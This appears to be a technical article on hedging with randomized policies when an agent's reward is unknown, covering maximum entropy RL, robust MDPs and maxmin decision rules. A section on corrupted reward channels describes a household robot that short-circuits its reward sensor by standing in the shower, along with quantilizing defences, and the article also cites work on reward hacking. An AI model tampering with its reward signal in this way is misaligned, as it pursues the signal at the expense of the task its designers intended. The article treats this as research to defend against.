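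If one wrong action is fatal, an agent that tosses a fresh coin each episode now survives the whole series with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), or about 0.09. This is far above 2^−10 because some series are very short. An agent that tosses a single coin for the whole series still survives with probability 1/2. If one correct action is enough, alternation is no longer certain to succeed, because there may be no second episode. Starting with a1, it succeeds with probability 0.90 if r2 is true, slightly below the 0.91 for fresh coins. Tossing a coin to decide which action goes first raises alternation's probability of success to 0.95.

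### Eysenbach and Levine's case for random policies

In 2019, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine used the once-is-enough payoff to try to explain the success of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a policy-entropy bonus to the ordinary reward. Its policies are always random, even though an agent that knows its reward and can see the state of its environment never needs to randomize.

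Eysenbach and Levine's paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describes a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. A physician who doesn't know a patient's illness is in a similar position, and must keep trying treatments until one works. Eysenbach and Levine judged a policy by the expected number of attempts it needs to succeed. If the policy produces the required behaviour with probability π in each attempt, that number is 1/π. Averaged over the agent's beliefs, the number is lowest when the policy chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief that it is the right one.

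Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the cookie is in the left jar. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should look left two-thirds of the time.

| Policy | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Always look left | infinite |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 2 |
| Look left with probability 0.8 each time | 2 |
| Look left with probability 2/3 each time (square-root rule) | 1.8 |
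| Look left first, then right | 1.2 |

This agent has a single prior but benefits from tossing a coin, unlike the agent in the earlier result, because it has no memory and must use the same probabilities in every attempt. An agent that remembers where it has looked does better without randomizing, as the last row shows. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledged that their assumption was strong, but considered it realistic where failure at one task gives no information about the true task.

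A maxmin agent without any prior still benefits from tossing a coin once. If it tosses a fair coin before every attempt, it needs two attempts on average to find the cookie, wherever the cookie is. It needs only 1.5 on average if it tosses once to choose the first jar and then opens the other if the first is empty.

Ghosh, Levine and colleagues made the role of memory explicit in an experiment where an agent had to guess what an image showed and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard learning algorithm produced an agent that repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or ruled out answers one by one, did better on new images. Elimination is the best strategy in this task, and the square-root rule is best only among strategies without memory. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a general-purpose entropy bonus can do arbitrarily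 badly, because the amount of randomness it produces need not match the agent's uncertainty.

Eysenbach and Levine's second argument concerns an adversary who chooses the reward. They proved that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst case over a certain set of rewards. But that set follows from the formula for entropy and may not resemble the candidate rewards the agent has in mind. For any set of candidates, some reward function makes the maximum entropy policy a maxmin policy, but their proof constructs that function from the maxmin policy, so the agent would have to know that policy already. In the earlier example with unequal stakes, where the agent should take a1 a quarter of the time, the two actions would need rewards of log(1/4) and log(3/4).

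The follow-up, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), extended the proof to changes in how the environment responds to actions. Its claims were also more cautious. Eysenbach and Levine wrote that the method is not necessarily the ideal approach to robustness and that the set of disturbances it covers is not always simple. In one simulation, the learned policy randomized little near areas with large penalties and more once it had passed them, which is what an agent would need if mistakes were fatal.

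The bonus can also have the opposite effect. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) constructed a two-step task in which the first action leads to a good or a bad state. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and choose one of the actions that give 1. But in the bad state the agent can act completely at random without reducing its reward, and with the entropy bonus included, that state is worth about −0.3, compared with −0.6 for the good one. A widely used maximum entropy algorithm learned to enter the bad state, while a standard algorithm learned the best plan. They found the same weakness in simulated control of a quadrotor drone, where a small error can be unrecoverable.

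More recent work has replaced the random policy with one that learns from its failures. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) trains language models to update their beliefs during a reasoning problem and switch strategies when one fails. It proves that such a policy can have an exponentially higher expected return than the best policy that depends only on the current state.

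## The best mixed policy when the reward is fixed but unknown

When rewards add up over time, an agent can calculate the best hedge without comparing schedules one by one, even if each action changes the situation it faces next.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a starting state, which may be random. Each action in each state has a reward and a probability of leading to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent knows all of this except the reward, which is one of several candidates and never changes. It acts forever, with a discount factor γ below 1.

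A history-dependent policy can use all past states and actions, while a stationary policy depends only on the current state. A stationary policy may toss a coin, but the odds must be the same every time the agent is in that state. The fresh coin is therefore stationary, but alternation and the single coin aren't, because both depend on what the agent did before.

### Counting visits

The expected total reward depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. These state-action frequencies are

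μ(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … The expected total is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. It is therefore linear in the reward: under an average of r1 and r2, the agent expects the same average of its two totals.

The running example has a single state, so the frequencies of a1 and a2 add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The fresh coin and the single coin both give each action a frequency of 5, and both have an expected total of 5 under either reward.

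With several states, the frequencies must also balance. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for every state s′

Σ μ(s′, a) = p(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a).

The left side adds up the frequencies of all actions in s′. On the right, p(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum counts arrivals in s′ from every state and action, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Grand-Clément shows that any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies of some stationary policy. Dividing each μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy's probability of taking a in s.

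Memory therefore cannot raise the before-the-toss value. For any policy, however it uses the past, the stationary policy with the same frequencies has the same expected total under every candidate reward, and so the same worst case. So if the set of candidate rewards is closed and bounded, some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomize, as in the running example.

This is consistent with the earlier examples in which memory helped. When the reward required going left twice or right twice, it depended on two steps together. That task fits into a Markov decision process only if the state records the first step, and then "keep going the same way" is a stationary rule. Payoffs with a threshold for the whole series don't fit unless the state also includes a running score. Alternation improved the after-the-toss value. Frequencies give no information about that value because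 they are expectations over the coin flips.

### The linear program

With finitely many candidates r1, …, rK, the agent can find its best frequencies by solving this problem:

maximize t, subject to

- t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) ri(s, a) for each candidate ri,
- the balance equation for each state,
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action.

The first set of constraints keeps t at or below the expected total under every candidate, so t is the guarantee. Because the objective and all the constraints are linear in t and μ, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of variables.

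In the running example with γ = 0.9, the constraints are t ≤ μ(a1), t ≤ μ(a2) and μ(a1) + μ(a2) = 10. Adding the first two gives 2t ≤ 10, so t is at most 5, and it reaches 5 only when both frequencies are 5. Dividing the frequencies by 10 gives each action a probability of 1/2, which is the fair coin. If a1 gives a reward of 3 under r1, the first constraint becomes t ≤ 3μ(a1). The solution is then μ(a1) = 2.5 and μ(a2) = 7.5, with a guarantee of 7.5, so the agent again takes a1 a quarter of the time.

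The program is more useful when the answer is harder to guess. Suppose the caterer has a fish kitchen and a meat kitchen in different towns, and starts at the fish kitchen. Each day the caterer either cooks or spends the day moving to the other kitchen. Under r1, cooking fish gives a reward of 1 and cooking meat gives 0. Under r2, these rewards are swapped. Moving gives 0 under both.

A caterer who tosses a fair coin every day to decide whether to cook or move wastes half the days on the road and guarantees only 2.25. The solution of the linear program has frequencies of 4.74 for cooking fish, 4.74 for cooking meat, 0.53 for moving to the meat kitchen and 0 for moving back. At the fish kitchen, the caterer should therefore cook with probability 4.74/(4.74 + 0.53) = 0.9 and move with probability 0.1. Once at the meat kitchen, the caterer should stay there for good. (A caterer who started at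 the meat kitchen would do the reverse, so the best policy can depend on the starting state.)

Other policies do as well or almost as well by the same measure.

| Policy | Before-the-toss value | Expected after-the-toss value |
|---|---|---|
| Each day at the fish kitchen, move with probability 0.1 | 4.74 | 2.24 |
| Toss once: never move (probability 9/19) or move at once (10/19) | 4.74 | 0 |
| Cook fish for six days, then move | 4.69 | 4.69 |

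The first two policies have identical frequencies, so they are equivalent in the linear program. But the single toss keeps the caterer in one kitchen for good, while the daily toss usually leaves some time for each dish. The third policy follows a calendar instead of a coin. Its before-the-toss value is 0.05 lower, but its after-the-toss value is more than double that of the daily toss. An agent that cares about actual totals should therefore use the linear program to find target frequencies, then look for the steadiest way to reach them.

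### Why unknown transitions are harder

Most research on robust Markov decision processes assumes that the uncertainty is rectangular, which for rewards means that the possible rewards in one state don't depend on the rewards in other states. The kitchens violate this assumption, because a client who rewards fish doesn't reward meat. The linear program still works, which Grand-Clément attributes to the total being linear in the reward: the worst case of a given policy is the smallest of K sums.

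If the agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, the problem is no longer linear. A change in one transition affects which states the agent reaches later, and these effects multiply. Each candidate for the transition probabilities also has its own balance equations, so the agent no longer has a single set of possible frequencies to search. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the general problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets of transitions, so a fast method for all cases is very unlikely to exist.

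The hedge can look the same in both problems. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied a business that wants to replace its current policy with one that does better under every plausible model of its customers or stock. In their example, one action improves on the current policy by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, and another action does the reverse. No deterministic policy guarantees any improvement, but choosing between the actions with equal probability guarantees 1/2. These are the same numbers as in the running example. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best such mix is NP-hard in general, and proposed an approximation.

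### The averaged reward behind the best mix

An agent that knows its reward before choosing a policy does at least as well as one that uses the best mix without knowing it. Without that knowledge, the agent commits to a policy and then faces the worst reward for that policy. If the worst reward applies first, the agent can choose the best policy for it. If r1 and r2 are the only candidates and γ = 0.9, the agent gets 5 when it commits first and 10 when it knows the reward first.

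We can also allow every average of the two candidates, qr1 + (1 − q)r2 with q between 0 and 1. Under such an average, a1 gives a reward of q and a2 gives 1 − q in every episode. In the first case the guarantee is still 5, because the total under an average can't be lower than the smaller of the totals under r1 and r2. In the second case the agent now gets 10 × max(q, 1 − q), which has a minimum of 5 at q = 1/2.

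This equality is called strong duality. Grand-Clément proves it for any set of rewards that is closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every average of its members). The expected total is linear both in the frequencies and in the reward, so the proof can use a minimax theorem of the type John von Neumann first proved in 1928.

Strong duality means that the best mix is also a best response to one particular averaged reward, the worst one for an agent that knows it. Under that reward, all the actions that the agent mixes in a state must tie. Otherwise, the agent could increase its total by taking the better action more often. In the running example, both actions give 1/2 under the worst average. With unequal stakes, a1 gives 3q and a2 gives 1 − q, so they tie at 0.75 when q = 1/4. For the two kitchens, the worst average puts a weight of 9/19 on r1, and cooking fish forever and moving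 at once are then both worth 4.74.

The weights also show which candidates limit the guarantee. If a candidate has weight q, a small increase in the agent's total under that candidate raises the guarantee by q times as much. Small changes in the total under a candidate with weight 0 don't affect the guarantee.

The averaged reward is useful for checking a proposed hedge, since no policy can guarantee more than the best total under any average of the candidate rewards. But the agent needs the separate candidates to find the right proportions for mixing. When both actions have an average reward of 1/2, "always a1" is also a best response, yet it guarantees nothing under r2.

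### Letting the agent see its rewards

Memory doesn't help because a history, as defined above, contains past states and actions but no past rewards. If it included rewards, memory would help in the running example, where seeing the reward once would reveal which candidate is true.

An agent that can see its rewards only needs the coin in the first episode, as before. With discounting, that episode is worth 1/2 in expectation and each later one has its full discounted value, so the guarantee rises from

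(1/2)/(1 − γ) to 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, it rises from 5 to 9.5. The gain is smaller for an impatient agent and disappears at γ = 0, when only the first episode counts.

With unequal stakes, an agent that sees its rewards doesn't need to randomize. It can take a2 first. If a2 pays 1, r2 is true and the agent continues with a2 for a total of 10. If a2 pays 0, r1 is true and the agent switches to a1, which pays 3 from then on, for a total of 27. This policy guarantees at least 10, compared with 7.5 for the best mix without feedback. No policy can guarantee more, because 10 is the highest possible total under r2.

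Observing the reward no longer helps if averages of the candidate rewards are also possible. The client might then like both dishes equally, which makes each dinner worth 1/2 whatever the caterer serves. Even a caterer who knew the reward from the start would get a total of only 5 in this worst case, and a stationary policy already guarantees 5 without observing the reward. Grand-Clément uses strong duality to prove that observation can't improve the guarantee whenever the set of rewards is closed, bounded and convex.

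Observation can still help. If a1 gives a reward of q and a2 gives 1 − q, an agent that looks at the first reward and then chooses the better action gets an expected total of 1/2 + 9 × max(q, 1 − q) at γ = 0.9. This is 9.5 if the client eats only one dish, 5.9 if q is 0.6, and 5 if q is exactly 1/2. An agent that keeps tossing a fair coin has an expected total of 5 for every q. The agent that looks does better unless q is 1/2, but maxmin ranks the two policies equally because they have the same worst case. A sensible maxmin agent needs a second rule to break such ties.

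The result also depends on whether the agent is unsure which of two rewards is the true one or thinks the true reward could be their average. A 50% probability that the client eats only fish is a belief about two candidates, while a client who enjoys fish and meat half as much as a favourite dish is a third candidate. Without feedback, the agent's expected totals are the same in both cases. With feedback, the difference matters, because observing the reward tells the agent which dish to serve in the first case, but in the second neither dish is better. One should therefore ask whether such a client could exist before adding averages to the set for mathematical convenience. If the caterer could rule out any q between 0.4 and 0.6, observing the reward would guarantee 5.9 instead of 5.

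### A penalty on concentrated visits

Often the agent has one best guess at the reward and knows only roughly how far off it may be. The candidates then form a ball around the guess, which is a convex set. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, worked out the guarantee for this case. Let r0 be the best guess, called the nominal reward, and let the candidates be all rewards r with ‖r − r0‖p ≤ α. The norm ‖x‖p is the p-th root of the sum of the entries of x, each taken as an absolute value and raised to the power p. For p = 2 it is ordinary length. The guarantee of a policy with frequencies μ is then

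(expected total under r0) − α‖μ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, q is also 2, and the penalty is α times the Euclidean length of the vector of frequencies. For a fixed sum of frequencies, the penalty is smallest when they are all equal and largest when the agent spends all its time in one state taking one action.

The formula comes from finding the worst reward for a given policy. The errors share a budget of α, and an error does most damage where the agent goes most often. For p = 2, the worst case lowers each reward in proportion to its frequency:

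r(s, a) = r0(s, a) − α × μ(s, a)/‖μ‖2.

Suppose the caterer's best guess is that fish is worth 1 and meat 0.9, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Always serving fish has a nominal total of 10, but the whole error may fall on fish, so the guarantee is 5. The best mix serves fish 4/7 of the time. Its frequencies are 5.71 and 4.29, with a length of 7.14, so its guarantee is 9.57 − 0.5 × 7.14 = 6. In the worst case, fish loses 0.4 and meat loses 0.3, which uses the whole error budget because 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². Both dishes are then worth 0.6, as strong duality requires.

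The size of the hedge depends on how the errors share their budget.

| Errors allowed (α = 0.5) | Best share of fish | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The two errors add up to at most 0.5 (p = 1) | 1/2 | 7 |
| Their squares add up to at most 0.5² (p = 2) | 4/7 | 6 |
| Each error is at most 0.5 (p = ∞) | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, both rewards can be too high by the full 0.5 at the same time. The penalty is then the same for every policy, so the caterer can simply serve the dish with the higher nominal reward. Mixing helps only if a large error in one reward limits how large the errors in the others can be.

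The formula explains why spreading visits across states, as in the state-entropy bonus that Ashlag and colleagues tested, can protect against errors in the reward. Gadot and colleagues derive the penalty from the errors that the agent needs to guard against. This is more useful than working in the opposite direction, as Eysenbach and Levine did for maximum entropy policies when they started from a bonus and worked out which rewards it guards against.

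The penalty depends on the frequencies in all states together, so an agent can't maximize the guarantee state by state. The usual step-by-step recursion for robust problems would be too cautious because it effectively enlarges the set of candidates to a rectangular one. Gadot and colleagues instead improve the whole policy by following the gradient of the guarantee, and prove that this converges to the best policy for p strictly between 1 and infinity.

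They first tested the method on small random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. They trained one policy with a single error budget for the whole reward function and another with a separate budget for each state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors, which neither policy had been trained on, and compared the two policies' averages over their worst 5% of totals. The policy with the shared budget did better, and its results depended less on the choice of α. The published settings list only one random seed, so the test shows that separate budgets can be too cautious, but not how often.

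The second test used two simulated control tasks, a car that must climb out of a valley and a four-legged robot that must walk forward. In each, a penalty applied within a range of actions or positions, and that range could change after training. When the range changed a lot, the new method outperformed both a standard learning algorithm and one that had trained on many different ranges. The new method also outperformed the standard algorithm when the range stayed the same, which Gadot and colleagues attribute to the general benefits of regularization. Part of its advantage under changed rewards may therefore have the same cause and have little to do with hedging.

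A ball treats all errors of the same size as equally plausible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced it with the set of all rewards that have a given correlation c with a proxy, the imperfect reward that the designer managed to write down. They measure the correlation over the states and actions that some trusted reference policy visits. If the proxy is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 there, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

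c × E − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − E²),

where E is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its visits depart from those of the reference policy. When c = 1 the agent can simply trust the proxy. As c falls, the formula gives less weight to the proxy and more to staying close to familiar behaviour. If the reference policy never takes some action, the correlation says nothing about its reward, and the worst case there has no lower limit.

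Both penalties come from the same maxmin rule, but they can lead to opposite behaviour. If the trusted reference policy always serves fish, a penalty on departures from it favours fish, while a penalty on concentration favours a mix. Maxmin also needs the candidate rewards to be on a common scale, so Liu and colleagues give them all the same mean and variance under the reference policy. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalized departures from the reference policy but optimized a single proxy reward.

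### When the observed reward may be wrong

An agent can use feedback instead of hedging only if it can trust the feedback. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that observe a reward in every state, though the observed reward may be wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. If the robot maximizes the reward it observes, it will stay in the shower.

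If any state could show any false reward, the agent is in the same position as the caterer without feedback. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible true reward function R, the function 1 − R could have produced the same observations. The agent therefore behaves identically under both, and its expected total rewards under the two add up to n over n steps, just as they do under r1 and r2. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that no agent can have a worst-case regret below half the regret of the worst possible agent.

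They get a much better guarantee from three assumptions:

- The agent can reach every state and stay in any state it likes.
- At most k of the N states show a false reward.
- High rewards are common: for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then draws one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays for good. (The name comes from earlier work by Jessica Taylor on agents that choose at random from their best options instead of taking the very best.)

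By the third assumption, at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold. At most k of them are false, so the agent draws a state with a true reward of at least δ with probability at least 1 − k/((1 − δ)N). A higher threshold promises a better reward but leaves fewer states to draw from, which gives the false ones a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(k/N), and the average regret per step is then, in the long run, at most

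1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are false, the threshold is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of the states pass it, and at most about one in 32 of those is false. The regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize the observed reward, or the expected true reward given a prior, can have regret close to 1.

The agent draws one of many states at random, only once, and the bound applies to its expected reward before the draw. An agent that draws a false state stays there and may never get any reward, which in this example can happen with a probability of about 3%. If the agent instead drew a new state from time to time, and stayed in each one much longer than it took to travel there, the bound would barely change and its actual average reward would come close to the expected one. In this calculation, the only reason to keep the first draw is the time lost in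 moving.

It matters that the agent randomizes over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions all lead to a false state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that adds randomness to its actions will nearly always end up in the false state, because most actions lead there. The quantilizing agent instead picks each state with probability 1/2. As with the five-course dinner, the agent has to randomize over the things that can be right or wrong as a whole.

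In many tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues define a version for these tasks that chooses randomly among policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states. Its guarantee is often weak, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

They also ran a small simulation on a grid with one false tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. With four good tiles and δ = 0.8, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.32 between runs. An even draw from the five tiles would average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so the spread is about as large as expected from a single random draw. With one good tile, an even draw would average 0.45, but the agent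 averaged 0.05 at the same threshold. Most tiles on the grid were worth only 0.1, so the third assumption failed and the bound didn't apply.

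## A fixed reward or one that may change

So far, the true reward has been fixed, meaning that it is the same in every episode. A changing reward may differ from episode to episode. For example, the caterer's client might want only fish on some evenings and only meat on others, without the caterer ever learning which evening is which.

The maxmin rule, which judges each policy by its worst case, can be read as a game against an adversary that knows the policy and picks the most harmful candidate reward. The adversary is only a way of keeping track of the worst case. If the reward is fixed, the adversary picks once, before the first episode. If the reward may change, it picks again in every episode, and the outcome depends on what it knows at that moment.

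The table shows the worst-case expected total over n episodes, where n is even and the agent gets no feedback.

| When the adversary picks the reward | Alternation | Single coin | Fresh coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first episode | n/2 | n/2 | n/2 |
| In every episode, knowing the policy and the past but not the current toss | 0 | 1/2 | n/2 |
| In every episode, after seeing the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

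The first row repeats the earlier result for a fixed reward, under which all three schedules have the same before-the-toss value.

In the second row, alternation earns nothing because an adversary that knows the policy knows every action in advance. It picks r2 whenever a1 is due and r1 whenever a2 is due. An agent that tosses a coin only once expects 1/2 in the first episode, when the adversary doesn't know how the coin fell. After that, the adversary knows which action the agent will repeat, so the agent earns nothing more. An agent that tosses a fresh coin each episode expects 1/2 every time, because past tosses don't help the adversary predict the next one.

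In the third row, the adversary sees the action and then picks the reward under which that action is worthless. Randomizing doesn't help, so the agent should take the safe action a0 if it has one, however little a0 yields.

Independent tosses are necessary only in the second row. Suppose that, given everything the adversary has seen, the agent will take a1 in episode t with probability p_t. The adversary can limit the expected reward in that episode to the smaller of p_t and 1 − p_t, which is at most 1/2. The expected total therefore reaches n/2 only if p_t is 1/2 in every episode, whatever happened before, so the agent must toss a fresh fair coin each time. Under a fixed reward, many other schedules also reach n/2.

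A compromise between the fresh coin and alternation is to toss a coin before every pair of episodes to decide which action goes first, then take the other action second. Under a fixed reward, this earns n/2 with no variance. But it loses part of the guarantee: against the adversary in the second row it earns only n/4, because the second action of each pair is predictable.

The single coin does badly in the second row because the adversary can react to the first action. If the adversary had to choose all n rewards in advance, knowing the policy but not the toss, alternation would still earn nothing, but the single coin would again earn n/2 in expectation because it gives each action an even chance in every episode.

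An agent that doesn't know whether its reward is fixed or may change gives up little by tossing a fresh coin each episode. If the reward is fixed, the expected after-the-toss value over a hundred episodes is only about 4 lower than with alternation. If the reward changes, alternation may earn nothing, even when the change isn't hostile. Suppose a client never wants the same dish two days running, and a caterer alternates between two dishes. If the caterer gets the first dinner wrong, the client will dislike every later one too.

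### How far the average holds

Against the adversary in the second row, the fresh coin's actual average is also close to 1/2 when n is large. Whichever reward the adversary picks, the next toss matches it with probability 1/2, regardless of what happened before. The agent's rewards therefore behave exactly like a series of fair coin tosses, and the adversary has no influence on their distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent variables, then gives

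P(average reward ≤ 1/2 − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 episodes, the probability that the average is 0.45 or lower is at most 0.7%. For any fixed ε, this bound goes to zero as the number of episodes n grows.

With unequal stakes, the adversary has some influence over the rewards. When a1 gives a reward of 3 under r1, the agent takes a1 a quarter of the time and expects 0.75 under either candidate. The adversary can choose between a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 3/4 chance of 1, and can base each choice on past results. The rewards are then no longer independent, but each still has an expected value of 0.75 given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding version of the inequality applies to such sequences and bounds the probability of an average of 0.75 − ε or lower by exp(−2nε²/9). For 1,000 episodes, the probability of an average of 0.6 or lower is again at most 0.7%.

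These bounds apply to each strategy of the adversary separately, not to the after-the-toss value. If the reward may change freely, one possible sequence of rewards mismatches every toss, so that value is 0 for every n. A fixed reward allows only two sequences, r1 throughout and r2 throughout, and a long series of tosses does reasonably well against both. More episodes therefore give Saito's agent a reason to accept the fresh coin only when the reward is fixed. When the reward may change, the agent still prefers a0 at 0.49 unless δ is above 0.98, however long the series.

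A client whose taste changes only rarely is an intermediate case. If N sequences of rewards are possible over n dinners, the expected after-the-toss value of the fresh coin is at least n/2 − √(n ln(N)/2). A taste that changes at most ten times in 10,000 dinners allows about 5 × 10³³ sequences, but the expected value is still at least 4,370 good dinners, or about 0.44 per dinner.

### What the adversary knows

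Grand-Clément makes similar distinctions for unknown transitions. In all three of his models, the adversary picks new transition probabilities at every step. In Model 1 it picks them after seeing the state and the action, in Model 2 after seeing only the state, and in Model 3 before seeing either. Model 1 matches the last row of the table. The caterer has only one state, so Models 2 and 3 both match the middle row.

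One of his examples restates the caterer's problem in terms of transitions. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action leads to which state, but it can see which one it reaches.

| Transitions (γ = 0.9) | Best guarantee | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.29 | Toss once, then use what the first round revealed |
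| Changing, picked before the action | 2.37 | Toss a fair coin in every round |
| Changing, picked after the action | 0 | Any |

Learning about the transitions can help the agent if they are fixed. If they may change at every step, the agent can't use what it learned in one round to predict the next. Grand-Clément proves that in Models 1 and 2 some stationary policy is always optimal, so memory can't improve the guarantee. He also proves that the adversary can do the most harm to a stationary policy by making the same choice every time it is in the same situation. The adversary may still combine one candidate's transitions in one state with another candidate's in a different state. He finds it surprising that changing transitions have more convenient properties than fixed ones.

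In Model 3, an adversary that can't mix candidates in this way may gain by varying its choice. Grand-Clément's example has two places and a single action, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it stays put. The adversary can send the agent to either place, or choose between them at random, but its choice must be the same wherever the agent is. Any choice repeated forever leaves the agent with some reward, but if the adversary alternates between the two places, the agent moves every time and gets nothing.

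In another of his Model 3 examples, the agent should change the odds of its coin over time. The agent is equally likely to start in a state where it can win at once or in one where it can't, and at first the adversary doesn't know which. One of the adversary's two options is less harmful because it gives an agent in the second state another chance to win later. The agent should therefore favor the action that wins under the other option, taking it with probability 5/8 at the first step. After that, the adversary can work out the agent's state, and a fair coin is best. This policy guarantees 5/16, while no coin with constant odds guarantees more than 3/10.

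*Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (Shapiro and Li, 2024) describes the same conflict as a game between nature and a controller. At each stage, nature picks a probability distribution from a permitted set at the same time as the controller picks its action. A controller that never randomizes gains nothing from this timing because nature can predict its action from its policy, so alternation earns 0 in both of the last two rows. Shapiro and Li prove that strong duality also holds at every stage of this game if the controller may randomize and the permitted sets are convex. The controller can then guarantee as much as one that sees nature's distribution before acting.

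They also define a static version of the game for cases where the permitted sets don't depend on past events. There, nature chooses its distributions for all stages at the start, like the adversary that had to write down all n rewards in advance.

Nature may also settle part of the uncertainty before the agent moves and the rest afterwards. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes a model in which the agent believes that nature has already chosen an unknown scenario, which is a set of priors. After the agent moves, nature picks one prior from that scenario. Randomizing may then remove some but not all of the effect of ambiguity.

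Suppose tonight's dinner has two scenarios. In the fish scenario, the probability that r1 is true lies between 0.7 and 1, and in the meat scenario it lies between 0 and 0.3. If the agent tosses a fair coin in the fish scenario, heads leads to a1, which is worth at least 0.7, and tails leads to a2, which may be worth 0. The average is 0.35, and it is the same in the meat scenario. The coin would be worth 1/2 if nature settled everything before the toss, and 0 if it settled everything afterward. Without a coin, each action is worth 0 in one of the two scenarios.

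Saito explained different reactions to the same coin by attitude, which he measured by δ, whereas Ke and Zhang explain them by beliefs about when nature moves. On their account, the caterer can investigate whether clients decide what they want before or after they see the menu. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, also base their model on attitudes to randomization and its timing. Their agent chooses its own set of priors, weighing a higher worst case against a penalty for adopting that set.

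### Identical and indistinguishable coins

The fresh coin's average converges because the agent knows the coin's probabilities. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, asked what an agent should expect from averages when it doesn't know the probabilities. In their example, someone tosses a series of unrelated coins, and the agent has the same, possibly very limited, information about each one.

An agent with a single prior would normally treat the tosses as independent and identically distributed, and so would be certain that the share of heads converges to one particular number. Epstein and Schneider consider this too confident, because the coins may differ even if the agent has the same information about all of them.

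Their own agent has a set of probabilities for heads, such as everything from 1/3 to 2/3, and applies the whole set to every toss, whatever the earlier tosses showed. This gives the agent no reason to treat one coin differently from another, though the coins may have different probabilities of heads within the set.

A choice between bets can show which view an agent takes. One bet pays 1 if the first toss is heads and the second is tails, and another pays 1 if the first is tails and the second is heads. A third, split bet pays 1/2 in either case. The table gives the lowest expected payoff of each bet, ignoring discounting, when every probability of heads lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

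| Bet | One coin tossed twice | Two coins, probabilities settled in advance | Two coins, the second probability may depend on the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then tails | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Tails, then heads | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Split bet | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/6 |

If both tosses use the same coin, "heads, then tails" and "tails, then heads" are equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so splitting the bet between them gains nothing. If the coins may differ, the worst case for "heads, then tails" is a first coin that favours tails and a second that favours heads. That is the best case for "tails, then heads", so splitting the bet is a hedge. A strict preference for the split bet therefore shows that the agent regards the coins as indistinguishable but not necessarily identical.

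The middle column is like an adversary that writes everything down in advance, and the last column is like one that reacts to the past. Gilboa and Schmeidler's notion of independence corresponds to the middle column, and Epstein and Schneider's to the last. Epstein and Schneider consider the middle column suitable for experiments that take place all at once, with no decisions in between. For a series of decisions they prefer their own notion, because an agent with the middle column's set of priors may later want to depart from its plan.

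By the strong law of large numbers, an agent with a single prior is certain that an average converges to its expected value. Epstein and Schneider proved a weaker law for their agent. In the example, that agent can be certain only that the share of heads will eventually lie between 1/3 and 2/3. The share may never converge, and the agent can't rule out either end of the interval. With two outcomes, this holds for any set of probabilities of the kind they consider, but with more outcomes they need a further condition on the set.

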